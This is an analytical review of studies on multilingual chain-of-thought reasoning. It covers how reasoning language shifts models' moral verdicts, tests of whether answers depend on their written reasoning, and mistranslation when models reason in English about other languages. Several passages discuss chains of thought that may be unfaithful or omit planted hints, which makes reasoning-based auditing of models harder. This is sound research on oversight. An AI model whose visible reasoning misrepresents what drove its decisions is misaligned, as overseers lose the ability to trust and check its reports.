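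Of the 13 models, nine ran in all four conditions: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Ernie, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and GPT-OSS-20B. The other four ran only with the dilemma and the reasoning in the same language, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese despite explicit instructions, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick produce no separate reasoning text. Getting models to reason in smaller languages may be harder still. In *The Brittle Compass* (2026), a study of Slovak media, only two models reasoned in Slovak, and only one did so consistently.

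The instruction for Chinese reasoning included the words "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" and required the output in Chinese too. It therefore set the language of both the chain of thought and the short explanation after the verdict, and gave the model a persona. A changed verdict could come from the chain of thought, the persona or the instruction as a whole.

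### How much each language matters

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted verdicts by an average of 7.16 points, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted them by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.88 and 3.34. Li and colleagues describe this in their abstract as twice the variance, although the figures are average absolute shifts. Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient.

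A repeat of the Reddit experiment used Google Translate instead of DeepSeek-R1 to check whether the result depended on the translator. Eight of the nine models completed all four conditions.

| Model | Input effect (points) | Reasoning effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 6.71 | 27.88 |
| DeepSeek | 2.78 | 10.41 |
| Nemotron | 0.80 | 7.69 |
| Qwen | 4.02 | 4.61 |
| GLM | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.65 | 2.77 |
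| Grok | 2.54 | 2.77 |
| Claude | 3.48 | 2.42 |
| Mean | 3.35 | 7.79 |

The average barely depends on the translator, but it is typical of few models. Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron account for the whole gap between the two effects. Both effects average 3.3 points across the other five models.

The per-model rates published for the original run don't reproduce its averages. Those rates give average effects of 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for input language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Reasoning language still has the larger effect, but some of the Reddit rates must be wrong. In the published rates, Grok's share of "wrong" verdicts on English stories rises by 19.2 points when it reasons in Chinese, yet the paper also reports that changing the reasoning language altered only 12% of Grok's verdicts on this set. A share can't move by more points than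 the percentage of verdicts that changed. Ernie's rates don't have this problem and match the description in the text.

Counting individual verdicts that flipped gives a different result from comparing shares of verdicts, where flips in opposite directions cancel. The two languages matter about equally on the Reddit dilemmas. Averaged over the nine models, 18.3% of verdicts flipped when the story language changed and 17.8% when the reasoning language changed. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language flipped more verdicts (16.1%) than changing the reasoning language (13.1%). So the claim that reasoning language matters twice as much holds for a model's overall harshness, but not for the chance that a given person gets a different verdict.

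Some of these flips may be noise. Li and colleagues ran each condition once at temperature 0, where a model chooses its most probable next word, and they treat such runs as deterministic. But models hosted by a provider can still answer identical requests differently.

### The instruction or the reasoning

With English stories, the models followed the instruction to reason in Chinese 98 to 100% of the time. With Chinese stories, several did not always follow the instruction to reason in English. DeepSeek complied in 74% of cases, Grok in 73%, and Ernie in 37% on the Reddit set and 0% on the Chinese one. On the Chinese set, Ernie judged story authors to be in the wrong 43.6% of the time under the English instruction and 31.5% under the Chinese one. Ernie never reasoned in English there, so a switch to English reasoning can't explain the 12-point difference. Something else in the instruction,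 perhaps the persona, must have changed the verdicts.

Among the six models that followed the reasoning-language instruction more than 90% of the time, the effect of reasoning language was 5.17 points and the effect of input language was 3.54. These figures are a better estimate for models that follow the instruction, though the six may differ from the others in more than compliance. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for a similar study, warns against treating the language a model actually used as if researchers had assigned it at random.

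Li and colleagues also tried to remove the persona. They gave Ernie, Qwen and Claude 30 stories with a new instruction to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the moral standards they would use in English. The original Chinese prompt had flipped 50% of Ernie's verdicts, 28.6% of Qwen's and 11.5% of Claude's compared with the ordinary English prompt. The new instruction lowered these rates to 36.7%, 25% and 7.7%. The paper labels Qwen's result a "genuine effect" because its rate fell least, but the drops amount to about four fewer flips for Ernie and one fewer each for Qwen and Claude. The test suggests that a plain request for constant standards doesn't make the verdicts constant, but it used too few stories to rank the models.

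An experiment in another language pair found a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise a fictional country in a board-game scenario. The country was already winning, and its opponent could not retaliate. Each cell shows how often the model recommended a nuclear launch in 30 runs:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
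|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

By Li and colleagues' formulas, the reasoning effect is 64.5 points and the input effect 21.5. But with the same English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, the model launched in only 40% of runs. Telling it to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised that to 93%, so adding the instruction had almost as large an effect as changing the language it named.

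Touchent attributes the effect to thinking in Japanese. When it reasoned in Japanese, the model wrote about moral duty and civilian deaths, though the prompt mentioned neither. But the required output format puts the chosen action before the written reasoning, so the visible Japanese text can't have caused the choice. Either the model reasoned privately first, in a language nobody recorded, or the language instruction affected the choice directly. The output order resembles that of a system that decides first and explains afterwards, yet the language instruction still changed the decision. The full four-way comparison covers only one model in one scenario. In the wider study, five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language of the prompt.

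Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, set the reasoning language by starting the model's reasoning with a word or two in that language, without using a persona. The prompt and the answer stayed in the user's language, so only the reasoning language varied. Each dilemma describes a character whose values determine the right answer, so they could score decisions as correct or incorrect. Making Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points out of 100 on average. After training on its own successful reasoning, the model scored 2.02 points above its original level when reasoning in the user's language.

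This result is a reason not to treat the native-language verdict as the true one. When no reasoning language was imposed, the untrained Qwen3-4B almost never reasoned in the user's language unless that was English or Chinese. Reasoning in Hindi for a Hindi speaker would have departed from its default, and on average such departures made the decisions slightly worse.

### Which moral considerations shift

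Li and colleagues also asked what changes in the judgement when the verdict does. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Five language models scored how far each story's author was guided by each concern, from −2 to +2. The team split authority into family and institutional authority, because the Reddit stories are mostly about families and the Chinese ones mostly about workplaces and public life. For every model and condition they then fitted:

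log( P(wrong) / (1 − P(wrong)) ) = β₀ + Σ β_d · score_d

Here β₀ is the model's general harshness, and each β_d is how much concern d moves the verdict. On the Reddit stories, switching to Chinese reasoning changed β₀ by 0.36 on average, twice as much as switching to a Chinese story. The story language affected the weights for purity, equality and authority more than the reasoning language did. When Ernie judged English stories, switching to Chinese reasoning lowered β₀ from 0.218 to −0.729, which reduces the chance of a "wrong" verdict from 55% to 33% for a story that scores zero on every concern.

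The order of the concerns stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the models become more or less severe and keep their priorities. Their paternity example suggests that priorities can change too, since English reasoning stresses equality and condemns the parents' power over the girlfriend, while Chinese reasoning stresses loyalty and the protection of the family line. But the team picked its case studies for their flipped verdicts and large shifts in moral emphasis, so the regression is a better guide to the usual effect of changing the language.

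The scores used in the regression are also not equally reliable. On 40 deliberately difficult cases, the models' median scores correlated with human scores at 0.65 for care but −0.27 for equality. The account of the paternity case relies on equality, so it is less secure than a claim about care would be.

### Different verdicts from similar reasoning

If the chain of thought settles the verdict, English and Chinese chains that make the same argument should reach the same verdict. An appendix tests this on 13,017 pairs of runs from the Reddit stories. Both runs in a pair use the same model and the same story in the same language, but one reasons in English and the other in Chinese. The verdict differed in 19.3% of pairs, and about two thirds of the changes were from "wrong" to "not wrong".

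The team then scored how similar the two chains of thought were, using a model that turns texts in different languages into comparable lists of numbers. In the most similar quarter of pairs, the verdicts still differed 14.5% of the time. When the explanations given after the verdict were also among the most similar, the verdicts differed in 2.9% of pairs.

The 2.9% is easy to misread because a model writes its explanation to fit the verdict it has just given, so choosing pairs with similar explanations mostly means choosing pairs with the same verdict. The 14.5% is more informative, but two chains about the same paternity test will share most of their content even if one ends by blaming the parents and the other by excusing them, and a general similarity score may barely reflect that difference. The Chinese chains also had only about a quarter as many characters as the English ones. Much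 of that gap would appear in a straight translation, since one Chinese character often takes the place of several letters, but some of the Chinese chains may have left out steps.

Li and colleagues attribute part of the change to the content of the reasoning and another part to the final step from reasoning to verdict. If they are right, a reader who checks the English reasoning and finds it sound could still mispredict the verdict that the same argument would produce in Chinese.

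### Asking for English reasoning about a Chinese text

The comparison closest to an English-pivot explanation uses the dilemmas that were Chinese to begin with, left in Chinese, and changes only the language of the reasoning. These are the shares of "wrong" verdicts for the six models that usually complied:

| Model | Chinese reasoning | English reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 32.1% | 35.0% |
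| GLM | 31.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 28.5% | 33.7% |
| Magistral | 31.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen | 25.3% | 27.3% |
| Nemotron | 31.8% | 19.7% |

Reasoning in English made five models' verdicts somewhat harsher and Nemotron's much more lenient, so no single correction would turn the English verdicts into the Chinese ones. More individual verdicts flipped than the shifts in the averages suggest.

We don't know how far this extends beyond moral questions. Li and colleagues can't tell whether their result is specific to Chinese or would hold for any language other than English, and their dilemmas are mostly everyday conflicts on which people also disagree. They point out that bilingual people, too, judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language. A bank's model that sorts payment complaints has less room for judgement, so its decisions may vary less between languages. In either language, the visible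 reasoning may also differ from what the model computed.

An auditor who changes the language a model reasons in may get an explanation of the wrong decision. Suppose the model in the paternity case normally reasons in Chinese, and an auditor who reads only English asks it to reason in English about the same Chinese text. The model condemns the parents and gives an argument about their power over the girlfriend. That argument may accurately explain the condemnation, but it doesn't explain why the model's Chinese-speaking users get the opposite verdict.

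## How much answers depend on reasoning written in different languages

Li and colleagues varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately, but they did not edit the chains of thought. Their results therefore can't show how far a verdict depended on its chain of thought. Researchers test this by damaging a finished chain and asking the model for its answer again. One team has done this with maths problems in 11 languages, and another with exam questions in eight.

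### The logic of the test

The test keeps the input the same, replaces the chain of thought with an altered one, and measures the model's reliance on its chain of thought by how much the answer changes.

Suppose a model has to work out how much a baker earns from 12 loaves at 3 euros each, and its chain of thought ends "so she earns 36 euros". An experimenter changes the 36 to 38. If the model now answers 38, it took its answer from that sentence. If it still answers 36, it may have read the number in an earlier line, which means it still used the chain. It may also have calculated the answer without writing anything, or remembered it from training.

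Cutting the chain short gives similarly ambiguous results. A model that gives the same answer may not have used the chain, or it may have finished the calculation from the part that was left. Low reliance in one test is therefore weak evidence that the chain had no effect on the answer. High reliance is easier to interpret, because the text must have affected the answer.

The test works only on text that comes before the answer, which rules out the rationales in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment.

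### A wrong number in the last sentence

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested eight models on 250 school maths problems, written in English and translated by hand into ten other languages. Six of the models are distilled versions of Qwen and Llama, which means they learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The number at the end of their names gives their size, so R1-Qwen-32B has 32 billion parameters. The other two models belong to the Qwen3 family.

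The team wanted each model to reason in the language of the question. Asking often failed, and models that ignored the request usually reasoned in English. So the team started the models' reasoning for them with a sentence in the target language, such as the German for "By request, I will begin to think in German". On a separate set of exam questions in Bengali, this raised the share of R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning sentences that were in Bengali from 2% to 94%, while its accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. Even with this opening, only 47% of R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning sentences on the German maths problems were in German.

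The team then changed a number in the last sentence of each chain and counted how often the model gave that wrong number as its answer. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published figures for each language.

| Model | English | Range over the ten other languages | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 46% | 16–69% | 45% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 46–71% | 59% |
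| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 28–63% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 40–61% | 53% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 33–65% | 49% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 7–56% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 3–10% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2–20% | 6% |

R1-Qwen-32B adopted the wrong number in 12% of English cases and in 40 to 61% of cases in other languages. The rate was clearly lower in English only for the two larger R1-Qwen models, although the paper describes this pattern as consistent. The three smallest distilled models adopted the wrong number about as often in English as in other languages. R1-Llama-70B adopted it less often in English than in most languages, but its rate in Chinese was lower still, at 7%.

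The paper also reports that larger models rely less on the end of their reasoning. In the Qwen models, the drop is mostly in English. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the English figure falls from 56% to 12%, while the average for the other ten languages falls only from 59% to 53%.

How often the model adopts the wrong number is a better measure here than how much accuracy it loses, which the paper also reports. R1-Llama-8B solved only 7% of the Swahili problems to begin with, so the wrong number could barely lower its score, but the model adopted it a third of the time.

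### Removing the last third

In a second test, the team removed the first, middle or last third of the reasoning chain. Removing the last third lowered R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 26 points in English, a larger drop than in six of the ten other languages. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Spanish and 14 in Chinese. On this test, answers in English depend on their reasoning about as much as answers in the other languages do. The evidence for the paper's conclusion that models rely more on their reasoning outside English therefore comes mainly from the wrong-number test and from the larger distilled models.

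The two tests disagree most for Qwen3. Qwen3-14B lost 75 points of accuracy without the last third of its English reasoning, yet it adopted a wrong number in only 7% of English cases. The paper suggests that the Qwen3 models may have seen the problems in training. That explanation fits poorly, because a model that remembered the answers should also cope with missing text. Perhaps these models state the result several times near the end, so changing one mention has much less effect than removing the whole passage.

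### Chains exchanged between languages

In both of these tests, the language of the question and the language of the reasoning change together. The team came closer to separating them by giving a model a question in one language and a finished chain from another. It then asked for the answer straight away. This is how often R1-Qwen-14B was right:

| | English question | Swahili question |
|---|---|---|
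| Chain written in English for the English question | 86% | 85% |
| Chain written in Swahili for the Swahili question | 33% | 26% |

Under the formulas Li and colleagues used for moral verdicts, changing the chain moves accuracy by 56 points on average, compared with 4 points for changing the question. The model follows the chain almost regardless of the question's language. This is less surprising given that a finished chain usually contains the answer, which the model only has to find.

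The language of the question still affects accuracy somewhat. When the reasoning was written in Chinese, accuracy was 74% on questions in German and French and between 83% and 88% on questions in all the other languages. German and French are both well represented in training data, so a shortage of text can't be the reason for the lower accuracy.

In the cell with an English chain and a Swahili question, the model wrote the chain after reading the problem in English. This differs from real use, where it would have to understand the Swahili first. Results for Telugu give some idea of what happens then. When the team merely asked R1-Qwen-14B to reason in Telugu, only 2% of its sentences were in Telugu, and it answered 32% of the Telugu questions correctly. When the team steered its reasoning into Telugu, it answered 38% correctly. Reasoning in another language, probably English in most cases,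 was no better, which suggests that the model had already misread the question. One way this can happen is through mistranslation within English reasoning, which the next section covers.

The team also translated the steered chains into English with Google Translate and gave the translations to the model. This changes only the language of the chain, as far as the translation preserves the content of the reasoning. Averaged over questions in all 11 languages, accuracy rose from 31% to 32% with Swahili chains and fell from 39% to 35% with Telugu chains. It stayed at 63% with Bengali chains and 84% with Chinese chains. The paper states that the English versions of both the Swahili and Telugu chains usually work better, but its figures support this only for Swahili, where the gain is about four problems in 250.

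So R1-Qwen-14B could use a reasoning chain about equally well in its original language and in English. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to read reasoning in English, although numbers are easier to translate accurately than the wording of a complaint.

### How early the answer is settled

If a model can give the right answer before that answer appears in its chain of reasoning, the rest of the chain may matter less than it appears to. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this on the same maths problems with three of the distilled Qwen models. They cut each chain off at 10% steps, from 0% to 100% of its sentences, and asked the model for its answer each time. They use the term "latent reasoning" for working something out internally without writing it down.

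Let a(r) be the share of problems the model solves after seeing a fraction r of its chain. Of those solved problems, let g(r) be the share where the right answer already appears in the visible part. Their latent reasoning score is

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

This measure is the share of problems the model solves before the answer appears in its written reasoning, averaged over all the points where the reasoning is cut off. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model solved about a fifth of the problems on the first try with no written reasoning.

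Both teams steered the language of the reasoning by starting the chain for the model, so their results for R1-Qwen-32B can stand side by side:

| Language | Latent reasoning score | Wrong number adopted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.53 | 12% |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 51% |
| German | 0.51 | 43% |
| French | 0.51 | 46% |
| Russian | 0.51 | 54% |
| Japanese | 0.47 | 57% |
| Thai | 0.46 | 61% |
| Chinese | 0.45 | 59% |
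| Bengali | 0.44 | 56% |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 60% |
| Telugu | 0.30 | 40% |

The model adopts a wrong number around four times as often in Spanish, German, French and Russian as in English, even though it works out the answer almost as early in those languages. Working out the answer early therefore can't be the whole explanation for its resistance in English, and why English stands out on that test remains unclear.

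Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is weaker in low-resource languages, but much of that difference comes from how many problems the model can solve in each language. The area under a(r) alone is 0.75 for English and 0.38 for Swahili. Dividing the latent score by this area gives 71% for English and 79% for Swahili. So when the model is right in Swahili, it is at least as likely as in English to be right before the answer appears. On competition maths, the English score drops to 0.06 and no other language exceeds 0.04, so the models need to write out far more of the work there.

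A model could also answer early from memory. The team took the problems that each model had solved without reasoning and changed one number in each, which should have made the old answer wrong. R1-Qwen-32B still gave the old answer in 27 to 47% of cases without reasoning and 16 to 26% with it, depending on the language. These figures slightly overstate the role of memory, because about a tenth of the edits mistakenly left the answer unchanged.

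How much an answer depends on the written reasoning also varies with training. Nemotron-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its chain of thought and then kept reasoning. The answer may not have depended on the text that followed.

A model can also reach the right answer without being able to carry out the steps a person would expect. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Gemma-3-27B questions that need two documents. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her post, chief of protocol. When at least one document was in a different language from the question, the model failed the first step when asked it separately for 12% of the English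 questions it had answered correctly, and for 33% of the Chinese ones. When the question and both documents were in Chinese, the figure was 16%.

The first document still influenced the answers in these cases, so the model used it even though it could not name the person when asked. A two-step explanation in English would make this process look more orderly than it was.

### Questions of knowledge and questions of reasoning

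Unlike maths problems, which have to be worked out, many everyday questions depend on facts. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds using 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Half of the subjects test knowledge, such as world religions and clinical medicine, and half test reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic. The four models tested have 4 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Aya families.

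For each answer, the team measured the probability z that the model gave it after the original chain, and the probability z′ that it gave the same answer after an altered one. Their main measure of reliance is

Δ log p = log z − log z′

The measure is about 0.7 if the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.50, and about 4.6 if it falls from 0.99 to 0.01. It therefore shows a loss of confidence even when the model's answer stays the same.

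They altered the chains in four ways and fitted a line relating models' reliance on their reasoning to the amount of text available in each language. The table gives the change in reliance for every tenfold increase in text. A negative number means models rely more on their reasoning in languages with less text.

| Change to the chain | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 |
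| Replace every character with a dot | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters and let the model finish | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On knowledge questions, the last three trends are statistically significant. On reasoning questions, only the first trend is significant, and it runs in the opposite direction. The paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as the one-word mistakes did, even though a paraphrase should keep the meaning. The team therefore counts the paraphrases as damage.

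English has almost eight orders of magnitude more text than Yoruba in the web collection the team used for its estimates. For the one-word mistake, the line predicts a difference in reliance of about 1.3 between the two languages, close to the 1.2 they observed. Arabic is much closer to English in amount of text, and the predicted difference between those two is only about 0.26.

The languages differ most clearly in how often the mistake affects the answer. On knowledge questions, it lowered the answer's log-probability by more than 0.01, a relative drop in probability of about 1%, for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Most of these answers stayed the same. On world religions questions, where the trend was steepest, the mistake changed 2% of answers in English and about 10% in Yoruba. Among the answers whose log-probability fell by more than 0.01, the average drop didn't differ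 significantly between languages. So more answers depend on the reasoning chain in low-resource languages, but those answers depend on it about as strongly as they do in other languages.

When a model gave usable answers to a question in both English and Yoruba, the mistake sometimes changed only one of them. On knowledge questions, it changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

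### Recall and confidence

Resck and colleagues propose the Reliance Hypothesis, which holds that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning when the model can't recall the answer directly. Asked about a religion in English, a model may recall the correct answer despite an error in its reasoning. It can recall less in Yoruba, so its answer follows the error. An algebra problem has to be worked out in any language, so the amount of training text in that language should matter less.

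They also tested whether confidence explains the trend. Adding the probability of the final answer to the analysis of one-word mistakes removed 87% of the trend on knowledge questions, but other measures of confidence in the same answer, such as the gap between the two most probable words, removed none of it. For two of the other alterations, the calculation removed more than 100% of the trend. Confidence and the amount of text also rise together so closely across the eight languages that their effects are hard to separate. Since confidence rises at nearly the same rate on both kinds of question, it can't explain why they differ.

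The correlation between models' confidence and their reliance on reasoning also disappears within languages. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, it is −0.97 across the eight language averages, so models rely more on their reasoning in languages where they are less sure of their answers. Among the answers within one language, it is −0.01. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, and it means an auditor can't find the Yoruba answers that depended on their reasoning by picking out the uncertain ones.

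The authors attribute the trend to how much a model knows in a language as a whole, so they see no contradiction. But a model knows some facts in Yoruba and not others, so one would expect the answers that change to be those where it lacks the fact. The confidence measure may hide this because it reflects the model's certainty after reasoning, and reasoning can make a model sure of something it could not recall. The runs with dots are closer to a test of recall, since the model has the question but no reasoning. Checking whether the answers that stay the same with dots also stay the same with a one-word mistake would test the hypothesis question by question.

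### How firm the contrast is

Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs contained both a chain and an answer in the required format, compared with 97% of the English outputs. The Yoruba share ranged from 69% for Qwen to 4% for Aya. Aya shows the largest contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions, and Qwen the smallest. On the main measure, Qwen's reliance on its reasoning when answering knowledge questions hardly varies with the amount of text. Qwen therefore gives the hypothesis the least support, although it has the most usable Yoruba data.

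Another model inserted the mistakes. It was instructed to change a single word per edit, but only 67% of its English edits and 56% of its Yoruba edits did so. Some Swahili edits rewrote or shortened much of the reasoning chain.

The contrast between the two kinds of question is −0.17 in the main analysis of one-word mistakes. It shrinks to −0.08 when only true single-word edits count, to −0.06 without Aya and Llama, and to −0.04 when each combination of model, subject and language must have at least 30 answers. The contrast is not significant in any of these three checks, but the trend on knowledge questions is significant in all of them. There is therefore better evidence that reliance on the reasoning rises in low-resource languages for factual questions than that reasoning questions behave differently. The evidence for the contrast is strongest in the test with dots, which doesn't need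 a second model to edit the chain.

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning may be most informative in low-resource languages. In Yoruba, the models' usable answers were right only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reading the reasoning chains could help explain why, but the reader would need to know Yoruba.

### Reliance and disclosure

A chain can determine an answer and still omit something that influenced it. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the chain mentions it. Resck and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that chains in many languages seldom mention these hints.

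Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought isn't necessarily unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint. They found that a hint can change the reasoning in the chain, and thereby the answer, even when the chain never mentions it. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. When they let models write more, the share of chains that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings, so many of the omissions may have come from a lack of space.

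Someone who reads only English needs to know whether the English reasoning affected the decision (reliance) and whether it leaves out anything in the Hindi message that also did (disclosure). A chain of reasoning could pass a test of reliance and still omit the clause in the message that most affected the decision.

### English reasoning about a text in another language

Both teams damaged reasoning chains written in the same language as the question. R1-Qwen-32B's 12% therefore describes English reasoning about English questions, and we can't infer from it how the model would treat English reasoning about a Hindi question. The same limit applies to the 4% in English and the 35% in Yoruba.

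The Reliance Hypothesis leaves open whether a model relies as heavily on English reasoning about a Yoruba question as on Yoruba reasoning. It should if the language of the question limits which facts the model can recall. If reasoning in English helps it recall facts it learned in English, reliance should fall. The exchanged chains provide a partial answer, showing that a model can follow an English chain closely when the question is in Swahili, at least when the chain is complete and ends in a number.

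A direct test would have a model reason about the same Hindi questions once in Hindi and once in English. Researchers would insert the same error into both chains of reasoning and count how often the answer follows it. The test would need questions that the model answers correctly in both conditions without the error, so that a difference in accuracy isn't mistaken for a difference in how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

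A bank can run a similar check on its own system if the model reasons in English before choosing a queue. An engineer would change "the money has not arrived" to "the money has arrived" in the English reasoning, leave the customer's Hindi message unchanged, and see whether the message goes to a different queue.

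## What is lost when a model translates a question into English to reason about it

A model that reasons in English about a Hindi question has to restate the question in English, and it can make mistakes in doing so. In the tests of reliance, researchers put errors into finished chains of thought. A mistranslation is the model's own error, usually made near the start, and the rest of the reasoning may follow from it. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) estimated how many wrong answers involve a mistranslation.

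They tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. One question set was MGSM, the 250 translated school maths problems that the damaged-chain tests also used, with Hindi, Malayalam and Danish versions added. The other was GPQA Diamond, 198 science questions that need expert knowledge, which the team translated into Danish and five Indian languages. They told each model which language to reason in and started its reasoning with a phrase in that language.

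The team intervened on the reasoning language and compared accuracy. Reasoning in English was generally more accurate. The gap was larger for languages with less training text, and much larger on the science questions than on the maths. Danish, which has plenty of training text, showed a smaller gap on the science questions than the Indian languages did.

English chains also looked more careful. When QwQ-32B reasoned about maths in English, a judge model counted more checks, subgoals and abandoned approaches. These do not guarantee sound reasoning, since a model can check its arithmetic several times while solving the wrong problem.

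### Counting the mistranslations

To estimate how often errors involved translation, the team took the questions that QwQ-32B got wrong when reasoning in English. They gave GPT-4o-mini each question with QwQ-32B's chain of thought, told it that the answer was wrong, and asked whether QwQ-32B had omitted or mistranslated anything from the question. The share of "yes" verdicts fell from 77% in low-resource languages to 30% in high-resource ones on the maths problems, and from 44% to 33% on the science questions.

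These percentages are shares of wrong answers, so they don't measure how often the model mistranslated. A lower share could involve more questions. If a model solved 90% of the maths problems and 60% of the science questions, 77% of the maths errors would be about 8 questions in 100, and 33% of the science errors would be about 13 in 100.

Native speakers of Hindi, Malayalam and Bengali checked the judge on 50 maths items per language. The published agreement statistics are enough to work out the counts behind them:

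| Out of 50 wrong answers | Hindi | Malayalam | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person found a mistranslation | 30 | 28 | 22 |
| Judge model found one | 29 | 28 | 25 |
| Both found one | 24 | 22 | 18 |

People found mistranslations in 80 of the 150 items and the judge found them in 82, but they disagreed on 34 items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54. The judge is therefore good enough to estimate the overall share of mistranslations in these three languages, but not to decide whether a particular answer went wrong in translation. Nobody checked the judge on the science questions or on any high-resource language.

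Saji and colleagues describe the share as the fraction of errors caused by mistranslation, but the judge only had to find a mistranslation. Nobody corrected the faulty sentence to see whether the answer changed. Chains that led to right answers may also contain mistranslations, and running the judge on those would show how much more common mistranslations are when the answer is wrong.

### The pen-pal problem

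One of the paper's examples is a Hindi maths problem about Mike, who had five pen pals and has stopped writing to two of them. In the paper's English version, the others "each send 2 letters a week that are 5 pages long", and Mike does the same in return. He writes a page in six minutes. How many hours a week does he spend writing?

Reasoning in Hindi, QwQ-32B wrote that Mike sends two letters to each of three people. That makes 6 letters, 30 pages and 180 minutes, or 3 hours, which is correct.

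Reasoning in English, it also worked out that Mike has three pen pals left. It then restated the next sentence as "each week, he sends 2 letters, each 5 pages long", which changes who sends the letters and omits that there are two per person. The model quoted the Hindi sentence after that, translated it correctly as "he does the same in return", and raised the possibility that it was ambiguous. Its final answer was 2 hours, the time it takes to write four five-page letters, so the model may have counted two letters sent and two replies.

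The Hindi is less clear than the authors' English version. Its literal meaning is closer to "they send 2 letters in each week", with "each" applying to the week and not to the people. A translation system had produced the Hindi question and probably dropped the "each" that applied to the pen pals. Replacing "they" with "he" was the model's own mistake, but a careful Hindi reader could also have been unsure how many letters there were. Some of the errors that the judge attributed to the model may also have come from the translated questions, although the team checked the translations by hand.

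### Faithful to a mistranslation

Someone who reads only English would find little to object to in the English chain, because it says that Mike sends two letters a week and the later steps can follow from that. A reader who also knows Hindi could find the mistake in the third sentence by comparing the chain with the question.

If the model reasoned from the mistranslated sentence, the chain of thought is a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, as in the earlier case of the bank's model that misread a message and sorted it based on that misreading.

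The chain could also be unfaithful. The Hindi question stays in the prompt, so a model can write a poor English paraphrase and still answer from the original. To check which one the model used, a researcher could correct the English sentence, as in the tests of reliance. If the answer changes from 2 hours to 3, the model had been working from its own mistranslation.

A clerk who reads no Hindi can't compare the chain of thought with the message, but he can compare it with a second translation from a different system. This would catch mistakes that the two systems don't share. It would not help much with an ambiguous message, since both systems might produce the same wrong reading.

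### Whether reasoning in the original language avoids the error

Saji and colleagues argue that the model would have avoided these errors by reasoning in the language of the question. It did so in the pen pals example, but a model can also misread a Hindi question while reasoning in Hindi.

In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) tested models in three conditions: English questions with English reasoning, questions in nine other languages with English reasoning, and those same questions with reasoning in their own language. The difference between the first two conditions shows what a model loses by understanding a question in another language, and the difference between the last two shows what it loses by reasoning in that language.

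The main test was 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 56.3% of them when everything was in English. These are its scores in the other languages:

| Question language | English reasoning | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 58.0% | 39.7% |
| French | 58.7% | 41.7% |
| Japanese | 55.0% | 6.0% |
| Afrikaans | 52.3% | 30.3% |
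| Thai | 51.0% | 21.3% |
| Latvian | 47.7% | 21.3% |
| Marathi | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Telugu | 45.3% | 17.3% |
| Swahili | 55.3% | 25.3% |
| Average | 52.6% | 24.2% |

Changing the language of the question lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and also changing the language of the reasoning lowered it by another 28.4. The 3.7-point drop includes the effect of everything that went wrong between the foreign-language question and the English reasoning, so mistranslation had a small net effect on this model's accuracy.

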